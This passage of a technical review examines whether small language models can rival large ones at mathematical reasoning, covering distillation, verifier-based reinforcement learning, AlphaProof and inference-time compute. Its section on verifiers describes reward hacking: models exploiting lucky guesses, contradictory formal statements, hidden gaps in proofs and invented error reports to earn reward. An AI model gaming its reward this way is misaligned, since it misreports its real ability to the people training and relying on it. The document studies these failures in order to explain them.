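These results suggest an argument that small models cannot be a real alternative to large ones:

1. The best small models learn from large ones.
2. A student seldom exceeds its teacher without further training.
3. So small models follow the frontier and cannot replace it.

There is good evidence that small models benefit from training on reasoning written by larger ones. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for one trained without them. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, starting with 7,500 traces from a 685-billion-parameter model.

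Pythagoras-Prover is a partial exception. Leang and colleagues built its 800,000 Lean-verified examples mostly with open models of at most about 30 billion parameters, but used a larger 235-billion-parameter model to write simplified problems. The smaller models may also have learned from larger ones. According to Li and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3 used on-policy distillation, so some of what one small Qwen model learns from another may have come from a large one.

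Students usually score below their teachers. In all 55 of Yang and colleagues' pairs, the student scored lower, even when it was larger than the teacher, but those students only imitated a fixed set of traces. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, every student that was larger than its teacher outscored it, by combining skills the teacher had gained through reinforcement learning with knowledge the teacher lacked. A teacher's score is therefore not a fixed limit for its student, but this does not help a small model overtake a large one.

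Verified self-training might allow a small student model to outperform its larger teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts. If a verifier filters out the failures, a student trained on the remaining solutions could learn to solve such problems more often than the teacher does. The student can then attempt new problems and train on its own verified solutions.

The 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover learned from Lean-verified proofs written by a 32-billion-parameter prover, then went through reinforcement learning and trained on its own proofs. Lean did not check all of its own proofs, but 87.8% of a random sample passed. It matched the 32-billion-parameter prover on a benchmark of altered competition problems. On the original problems, it beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by 86.1% to 82.4% with 32 attempts per problem (pass@32).

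This is the best counterexample to the argument, but it has weaknesses. Leang and colleagues altered the benchmark problems with the method they had used to make training data, which may have favoured their model. It is also unclear how much the verifier contributed. Yu and colleagues found that training on wrong traces helped almost as much as training on correct ones, though filtering may matter more in Lean, where one bad step makes the whole proof fail. Both benchmarks also consist of competition-style problems, for which there are plenty of solvable exercises to train on.

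The argument also fails to distinguish between needing a larger model during training and needing one in use. Once trained, QED-Nano can write a proof without its teacher, so for everyday use a small model can replace a large one on any task it does well enough.

Dependence on a larger model is harder to avoid during training, but that model need not be closed. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can use it to generate more reasoning traces. Small models can therefore keep improving for some time even if the leading companies stop sharing their models' reasoning. To surpass the available teachers, they would have to learn from their own verified work. DeepSeek's researchers likewise concluded in 2025 that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement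 learning.

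## Reinforcement learning with verifiers

With reinforcement learning, a model can learn from problems that no teacher has solved for it, as long as a verifier can score its attempts. Expert iteration also works this way, but it uses only the correct attempts, while most reinforcement learning uses the failures as well.

### The training loop

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16.
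2. A verifier gives each attempt a score, called the reward. In the simplest case, this is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program changes the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

To decide which attempts count as better, many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. In the version that *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

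advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives each correct attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces the useless steps in a correct solution.

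If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

This is a serious problem for a weak model. If it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that a group of 16 contains a success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15, so about 85% of the groups are wasted. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 98% are wasted. A group of 64 raises the chance of a success to 47% at the 1% rate, but takes four times as much compute.

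Small models at least need little compute per attempt. For the 4-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, writing 16 traces of 20,000 tokens and training on them takes about 10¹⁶ operations. The model with 400 billion active parameters needs more than that to write one such trace. But more attempts don't help on a problem that the small model almost never solves.

Developers therefore choose problems by success rate. Moshkov and colleagues kept 9,597 problems that their model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by a grader model. This makes training efficient, but it leaves out the problems that the model can't yet solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems most require new ways of reasoning, and argues that the model needs outside help with them before it can learn anything from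 rewards.

### What verifiers can check and how they fail

Training reinforces any attempt that earns a reward, including wrong ones that the verifier accepts. When this raises a model's reward without improving the ability the reward was meant to measure, researchers call it reward hacking. How easily it happens depends on the verifier.

| Verifier | What it can check | How it can be fooled |
|---|---|---|
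| Answer matching | Final answers, against a stored one | A lucky guess, or errors that cancel out |
| Lean | Proofs written in Lean | A formal statement that is easier than the intended one |
| Model with a rubric | Prose proofs, against a marking scheme | A convincing argument with a hidden gap |
| Trained proof checker | Prose proofs, without a reference solution | Errors that the checker has not learned to find |

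Answer matching takes little compute and works well for contests such as AIME. However, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with it still often write invalid proofs, and often accept ones with obvious flaws. Even comparing answers can require judgement. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that, while training a trillion-parameter model, its developers found fixed rules unreliable once answers could take several valid forms, so they used a language model as the judge.

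When Lean checks the proofs, the weak point is the formal statement of the problem. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) checked a Lean benchmark of contest problems and found that some statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could learn to look for contradictions instead of proving theorems.

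Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano using rubrics, which list the steps that earn points, and a 20-billion-parameter model did the grading. With partial credit, the model can learn from a group of attempts even if none is fully correct. But different model graders may make the same mistakes, and averaging over more graders does not remove an error that they all share. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues' verifier gave their system about 32 points, and so did a separate jury of models that they ran afterwards. The official score was 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the human graders gave one point each.

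### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the checker

Shao and colleagues tried to make a proof checker reliable by training another model to check it. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs written by a model as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier then learned to predict these scores, with a reward of

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting nonexistent errors. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured this quality, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

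The researchers then used the verifier to train a proof writer that also had to assess its own proofs. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A model could score 0.24 for a worthless proof if it correctly described what was wrong with it, but scored nothing if it claimed the proof was correct. Moshkov and colleagues later adopted most of this design but dropped the reward for self-assessment.

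As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. For each new proof, the system ran many independent checks and had the meta-verifier review every report of an error. The proof received the lowest score in the reports that held up, provided there were enough of them, and full marks if none did. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. These results required a large search, with 64 checks of every candidate proof. Human experts graded the results, so the scores do not depend on the verifier being right. But the model has 685 billion parameters, so its success does not show that a small model could learn to check proofs equally well.

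### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, has a proof network with only 3 billion parameters. It writes proofs in Lean using tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q.

AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. A position consists of the current assumptions and the remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. Each move subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. The network reads a position, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and builds a tree of the resulting positions, concentrating on the most promising branches. When a goal splits into parts, every part must be proved, and the search favours the one that looks hardest.

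AlphaProof's network was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then learned from 300,000 steps of human proofs in Lean's library. Reinforcement learning required far more statements than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, with many translations of each problem. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, this translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems on the first try. Wrong translations were still useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them like any other statement.

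In the main training loop, a scheduling program picked a statement and started a search for either a proof or a disproof. The network then trained on the steps of every proof and disproof that passed Lean's check, but not on failed attempts, so the method is closer to expert iteration than to GRPO. The scheduler picked statements with mixed results more often and allowed longer searches after failures. The loop took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's accelerator chip), and the translation took about 100,000 more.

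For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again at test time. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and then variants of the best variants, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network goes through the training loop on these and on the original problem. The network learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, but it can succeed on the easier variants and learn from them.

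The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks: high-school contest problems (miniF2F), past Olympiad problems other than geometry, and Putnam problems.

| Computation per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
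| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network, given two minutes on one chip, solved more than five times as many Putnam problems as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which solved 5.3% of the same set. A small network can therefore beat a far larger one at formal proof, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because AlphaProof also had its own search program and 80 million training statements.

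AlphaProof's later gains required much more computation. Going from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days per problem, a thousandfold increase, added 17 percentage points on the Putnam problems. At 500 TPU-days each, the 189 problems require 94,500 TPU-days, more than the main training loop. Results also varied by subject. With test-time training, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

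At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of test-time training. Human experts translated the problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved many of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

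AlphaProof relied on Gemini for translations, variants and candidate answers, so the system as a whole was not small. Hubert and colleagues think training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Reinforcement learning alone might eventually let a small model catch up with a large one if it can teach the small model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the model's starting abilities limit how much it can improve.

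Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. On AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that the original could not.

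Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose, for example, that a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%, because the model now nearly always tries the approach that works for A. Average pass@1 rises from about 16% to 45%. Average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%, because the chance of solving B at least once drops from 92% to 23%.

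Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest AIME problems they had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are tiny, but the pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing is much less likely to work.

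By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's traces scored well above the original model at every number of attempts, so distillation had improved it in a way that extra attempts could not.

Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, longer training with the company's earlier method, ProRL, could extend what a model can solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, uses more attempts per problem.

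*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities out of simpler ones. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about a third of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes it can now do something new. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as an ability.

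In October 2026, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they had started from, all of which already wrote long reasoning traces. Yang divided each change in score on physics and mathematics problems into three parts:

- *Finishing*: the model more often answers before it reaches the token limit.
- *Reliability*: its finished answers are more often right.
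- *Reach*: it solves problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases.

With tight token limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough room to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that the starting model did not, but only about five of these (3.5%) held up when Yang took more samples or read the solutions. For ProRL v2, the whole gain on physics at the training token limit came from finishing. These results do not rule out new abilities on other kinds of problem.

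In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied why reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but replaced its preferred token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the original model with these substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which supports the finding that training reduces variety. However, 4% of a typical response is about 250 tokens, enough to include important mathematical decisions, so the original model may not have been able to find the solutions by itself.

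AlphaProof is the best evidence on the other side. Its final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with far more search. It learned under very different conditions, with millions of statements of varying difficulty and a search program that could find proofs the network alone would miss. This fits the view in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when combined with search, interaction or new information.

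As of late 2026, the evidence is that ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with known answers mainly makes a model more reliable. It is not yet known whether much larger training runs would change this, and few outsiders can afford to test it.

### What this means for small starting models

Reinforcement learning can teach a small model to solve a problem often if the model already solves it on rare occasions. A model that never solves it first needs help, which can come from a teacher's traces, easier versions of the problem, or search. DeepSeek found that traces can help a smaller model more than reinforcement learning alone, and *Ring-Zero* confirms this. The paper applies reinforcement learning directly to two pretrained mixture-of-experts models. The model with a trillion total parameters reached 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, and the one with 104 billion reached 65.3%. Distillation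 brought the smaller model to 78.0%.

*Ring-Zero* concludes that large models benefit disproportionately from reinforcement learning, and that the gap widens on harder benchmarks. Its figures support this only weakly. The larger model led by 16 to 22 points on all six contests, and its smallest lead was on the contest where both models scored lowest.

If Lean can check every attempt, a user can get part of the benefit of greater reliability by running the model from before reinforcement learning more times. Reliability matters far more for prose proofs, because someone has to read them. Reinforcement learning therefore helps a small model match a large one mainly in success rate per attempt. It helps less when both models have unlimited attempts, and may even make it harder for the small model to match the large one.

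### Statements worth proving

Even a perfect verifier covers only part of mathematical research. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) divides this research into discovering patterns, proving theorems and constructing counterexamples. AlphaProof's training rewarded proofs and counterexamples, since the system tried both to prove and to disprove statements. But the statements came from existing problems and Gemini's variants of them, and Lean cannot be used to check whether a statement is worth proving.

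AlphaProof's scheduler ranked statements by "interestingness". A statement counted as interesting if the system had rarely tried it or had solved it only some of the time, which made it useful for training but not necessarily for mathematics. A random identity that the system sometimes proved would rank above a deep conjecture that it always failed to prove.

A verifier can reward some ideas indirectly. If a proposed lemma leads to a proof of the target theorem, the proof is evidence that the lemma was useful. This works only once someone has chosen the target, and it gives no credit for a good idea whose benefits appear years later in another field. Developers could instead train a model to predict which results mathematicians will find interesting, but a proof-writing model rewarded by that model might learn to imitate the style of important papers. Hubert and colleagues accept that research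 requires building theories as well as solving problems, and describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste as an open question.

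## What inference-time compute can and cannot buy

A mathematician who cannot train a better model can still let an existing one do more work on each problem. There are four main ways to spend the extra computation:

- *Longer reasoning*: the model writes a longer trace before it answers.
- *Independent attempts*: the model starts from scratch many times, and a person or a program picks one of the results.
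- *Cycles of summary and revision*: the model works for a while, summarises what it has found, and continues from the summary.
- *Search guided by a verifier*: a program scores partial solutions and has the model continue the promising ones.

Strong systems usually combine many separate attempts with rounds of revision. The system that Moshkov and colleagues entered in the 2026 Olympiad made 384 attempts at each problem, then used a verifier's criticisms to revise the best ones in up to seven more rounds.

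### What a small chance of success costs

Independent attempts are the easiest to analyse. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p each time it tries. It fails with probability 1 − p, and because the attempts do not affect each other, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems, where p is the probability that a single independent attempt solves a given problem. Averaging p before applying the formula gives the wrong result. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, its pass@10 is 50%, but putting the average p of 0.5 into the formula gives 99.9%.

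Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers run N attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. With 3 correct attempts out of 24, the estimated pass@8 is 72%. Substituting p = 3/24 into the simpler formula gives 66%, and this method underestimates pass@8 on average.

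The formula also gives an exchange rate between small and large models. Suppose one attempt with the large model costs as much as 100 with the small one, and the large model succeeds half the time. The small model matches it at equal cost if 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.5, which gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.7%. A model that fails more than 99% of the time can thus be as good as one that succeeds half the time, provided that a perfect verifier picks out its successes. The price rises quickly once p falls below that level:

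| Small model's chance per attempt | Attempts needed for a 50% chance | Cost, in large-model attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 0.14 |
| 0.7% | 99 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 7 |
| 0.001% | 69,000 | 690 |

The problem in the last row is hopeless for the small model in practice, even though its chance of success is not zero. With 690 attempts of its own, the large model would be almost certain to succeed.

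If long traces reduce the large model's compute to 60 times the small one's, the small model needs a success rate of 1.1% instead of 0.7%. The required rate also rises if the small model needs longer traces than the large one.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts by sampling two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, up to 10,000 times per problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. When both models used the same number of operations, the smaller one always solved more problems in school mathematics, competition mathematics and formal proofs in Lean. The larger one almost always solved more programming contest problems.

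Repeated attempts greatly improved the results of some very weak models. Gemma-2B, with 2 billion parameters, went from solving 0.02% of the programming problems in one attempt to 7.1% in 10,000. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics, although with 10,000 tries at a short numerical answer, many of the successes could be lucky guesses. But eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, did not solve a single programming problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. If so, they lacked knowledge that repeated attempts did not supply.

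### Choosing among the attempts

Without Lean or another reliable checker, most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappears. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per competition problem with the smaller Llama model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried three ways of choosing one answer per problem without looking at the solutions: taking the most common answer, taking the one that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) scored highest, and combining the two. The largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

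Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer turns up in 5% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 20%, more attempts make the wrong answer more certain to win. A good verifier could still pick out the right answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 traces that had reached correct answers to school problems, and the reasoning was valid in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved.

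For proofs of open problems, the verifier has to be extremely good, and a weak generator needs a much better one than a strong generator does. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct proof and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Among the accepted proofs, correct ones outnumber wrong ones only if f is smaller than about p, the model's success rate. In the last row of the table, 69,000 attempts yield 0.7 correct proofs on average. A verifier that accepted 1% of the wrong proofs would leave a mathematician about 690 of them to read. At p = 50%, the same verifier would accept only one wrong proof for every hundred correct ones.

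Moshkov and colleagues measured such error rates for their own verifiers on 300 proofs, using a separate jury of three models to decide which were correct. Their strictest practical rule required full marks in all 16 judgments by two versions of their model. It accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs but also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring full marks in only 14 of the 16 judgments let through 17% of the wrong proofs. The sample contained many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so a verifier would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary failures. Still, accepting 1% of wrong proofs is far too many for a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

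As at the Olympiad, the model graders could all make the same mistake. One of the 25 proofs that the strict rule accepted was invalid, and an explicit counterexample refuted its answer. All three versions of the model had given the proof full marks eight times out of eight.

### Checking every step

A verifier can save far more computation by checking work during an attempt than by checking it at the end. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. If the probability of getting each step right rises to 0.99, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%, more than a hundred times as often.

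If a checker checks only finished proofs, the weaker model needs 194 attempts on average, or about 9,700 steps. If it instead checks each step as soon as the model writes it, and the model repeats any step that fails, each step takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 tries on average. The whole proof then takes 50/0.9 ≈ 56 steps, close to the stronger model's 51. If the weaker model is much smaller, it also needs much less compute. AlphaProof gets part of its strength in this way.

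The example assumes a perfect checker. If the checker misses one wrong step in five, about 2% of the steps it accepts are wrong, and the finished proof is correct only a third of the time. The checker must also identify useful steps. Lean can confirm that a step is legal, but a legal step may not help complete the proof.

The steps must be independent too. In a real proof, a bad choice at step 3 can make step 20 impossible, so no number of tries at step 20 will help. A search program has to detect this and go back to step 3.

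For proofs in prose, the step checker has to be a model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict how likely the model writing the solution was to reach the right answer from a partial solution. They had first trained a checker on people's ratings of individual steps in GPT-4's solutions, but even picking the highest-scoring of several attempts exploited that checker's mistakes, probably because their own model's solutions looked different from GPT-4's. A larger search can make this worse because it is more likely to find a wrong argument whose error the checker misses.

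### When one step needs a new idea

Checking and retrying helps least when the difficulty is concentrated in one step. Suppose 49 of the 50 steps are routine, each with a 90% success rate, but the other needs an idea the model produces once in 100,000 tries. An unchecked attempt at the whole proof succeeds about once in 17 million times. With a perfect checker at every step, the proof takes about 100,050 step attempts, and all but about 50 of them are at the hard step, so making the model more reliable at the routine steps would save almost nothing.

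A large model that produces the idea in one try out of ten needs about 60 steps. Even if each step took a hundred times as much compute, it would finish the proof with about a seventeenth of the compute the small model uses. The small model's best chance is to get the idea from elsewhere, such as a paper, a colleague or one call to a larger model.

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, tested how much a missing idea matters. They collected 35 hard problems from 2026 olympiads and wrote a solution sketch of at most 25 words for each. Four closed general models first tried the problems without help. When a run had not produced a valid proof after 600,000 tokens, the researchers gave the model another 200,000, with or without the sketch. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, and a panel of former olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of 50.

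| Model | Failed runs | Solved with more tokens | Solved with more tokens and a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 71 | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 8 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 3 | 20 |

In total, 15 of 176 failed runs succeeded when given only 200,000 more tokens of reasoning, and 77 succeeded when given the same number of tokens and a 25-word sketch of the right approach. Sketches belonging to other problems did not help in a separate test, so the content of the sketch mattered.

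However, 99 runs failed even with the sketch, so having the idea was often not enough. The sketch also helped the weaker models less. With a sketch from the start and 200,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 104 of 105 runs, and Muse Spark succeeded in 48. None of the four models is known to be small, and a small model might be even worse at turning a sketch into a proof.

### One long attempt or several short ones

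Hasan and colleagues turned this distinction into a formula. They divide the computation into blocks of 200,000 tokens. In each block, a model that has no workable strategy yet finds one with probability α. Once it has a strategy, it completes the proof within j blocks with probability ε(j), counting the block in which it found the strategy. The chance of success within K blocks is then

s(K) = α ε(K) + α(1 − α) ε(K − 1) + … + α(1 − α)ᴷ⁻¹ ε(1)

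Each term covers one block in which the model might find a strategy. Suppose α is 0.1, and the model always finishes within the block once it has a strategy. One attempt of two blocks then succeeds 19% of the time, and so do two separate attempts of one block each. Now suppose the model finishes within one block only half the time, but within two blocks 90% of the time. The long attempt then succeeds 13.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.5), while at least one of the two short attempts succeeds only 9.75% of the time, because a short attempt may run out of tokens partway through a good proof.

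The models differed in how much they gained from longer attempts. On a larger set of 57 problems, GPT-5.5 with a sketch completed 162 of 171 runs within one block, so it had little to gain from longer attempts beyond more chances to find a strategy. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight. When an attempt was unfinished, Opus usually did slightly better if it continued, while Muse Spark did much better if it started again. Muse Spark was the weakest of the four, but one model is not enough to conclude that weak models should restart.

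Raising a small model's token limit is often not enough to make it reason for longer. Developers usually train models to answer within a certain length, and the models then stop at about that length. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model finished 99% of its reasoning traces within 16,000 tokens, although it can read texts of up to 262,000 tokens. Models pushed beyond their usual length tend to repeat themselves.

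### Reasoning Cache

Wu and colleagues get around this limit by never asking for a long trace. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. The model reasons about the problem for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, covering the approaches it has tried and its conclusions so far.
3. The software discards the trace and starts a new one from the problem and the summary.

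One example problem asks for a set of square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. The first summary records the candidate 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, and the next trace starts by checking it. The model most often used summaries to check earlier results, but it also often tried a different approach.

The method relies on the model being better at improving on a summary than at solving the problem from scratch. Wu and colleagues strengthened this skill with reinforcement learning, giving the model a problem with a summary from an earlier round and rewarding it for a correct answer.

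On the November 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the original model scored 39.8% with a single trace. Twelve rounds raised this to 56.7% without special training and to 66.3% with it. At 512,000 tokens, the trained model reached nearly 70%. By the 2N rule, generating 512,000 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter of the computation of one 20,000-token trace from the earlier example's model with 400 billion active parameters. Starting each trace afresh also keeps the text short, so the computation per token does not grow as it does in one long trace.

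Cycles seem to be a better use of computation than independent attempts. On olympiad problems with short answers, one run of 256,000 tokens was clearly more accurate than a majority vote among 16 separate traces with the same total length. However, the difference is partly due to the selection method, since voting is a weak way to choose an answer.

A harder test used problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 independent attempts. With 16 runs of 256,000 tokens each, the untrained model solved 20% of them at least once, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Each run had 16 rounds, so the 16 runs also produced 256 traces and used a similar amount of computation to the independent attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method solves problems that parallel attempts cannot.

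This probably overstates the advantage. A problem with a success rate of 0.3% per attempt has a 46% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and a 54% chance of being solved in the next 256. A second batch of ordinary attempts would therefore have solved some of the problems. Running that batch would show how much the summaries contributed.

Wu and colleagues expect the method to help little when a problem requires going through many cases, because a short summary cannot record them all. The training rewards each round for reaching the right answer, so it discourages rounds that only gather information for later ones. It also needs problems with known answers, although Qu and colleagues later adapted it to proofs by using a grader model.

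### Dividing a budget between size and inference

Snell and colleagues made the best-known early comparison between using a larger model and giving a smaller one more inference compute. They tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on high-school competition problems against a model about 14 times as large, which made a single attempt at each problem. To make the comparison fair, they counted training compute as well as inference compute.

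Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and will write I tokens in use. A model M times as large costs M(6ND + 2NI) operations in total. If the small model instead writes f times as many tokens, it costs 6ND + 2NIf. The two are equal when

f = M + 3(D/I)(M − 1)

With M = 14, the allowance depends heavily on how much people will use the model. The small model can write 258 times as many tokens per problem as it otherwise would if the ratio of tokens in use to tokens in training is 0.16, but only 16 times as many if the ratio is 22.

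When the inference allowance was generous, a smaller model with extra inference beat the larger model on easy and medium problems, and on some hard ones. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model did better. The larger model also tended to do better when heavy use made the allowance small.

A mathematician who downloads a finished model can ignore the compute used to train it, so for the same compute a small model can generate M times as many tokens as the large one, which here is 14 times as many. A developer deciding what to train has more reason to choose a small model, because training compute counts too.

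Snell and colleagues also found that the best way to use a fixed amount of compute depends on the problem. On easy problems, repeatedly revising one answer worked best, while hard problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. Choosing the method by difficulty took 64 samples to match the results of 256 independent attempts. But to measure the difficulty, they first sampled each problem 2,048 times, and they didn't count those samples in the compute used.

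Later work has reached different conclusions depending on what it counts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates the best model size for a single compute budget that covers both training and repeated sampling. The best model is much smaller, and trained on much more text, than the usual rule for training alone recommends. This favours small models, but the calculation is based on pass@k, so it assumes that someone can identify the correct attempt.

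*Kinetics* (2025) counts memory traffic as well as arithmetic, and concludes that earlier work significantly overestimated the effectiveness of small models. In long traces, fetching the stored numbers for earlier tokens takes more time than the calculations with the model's parameters. In tests on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, extra inference was more effective above a certain model size. Reasoning Cache avoids much of this memory traffic by keeping contexts short, so the conclusion applies mainly to long, unbroken traces.

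The better method can also depend on whether speed or token use matters more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that a 32-billion-parameter model needed fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy when it reasoned for longer, but got there up to 1.6 times faster with parallel attempts and a vote.

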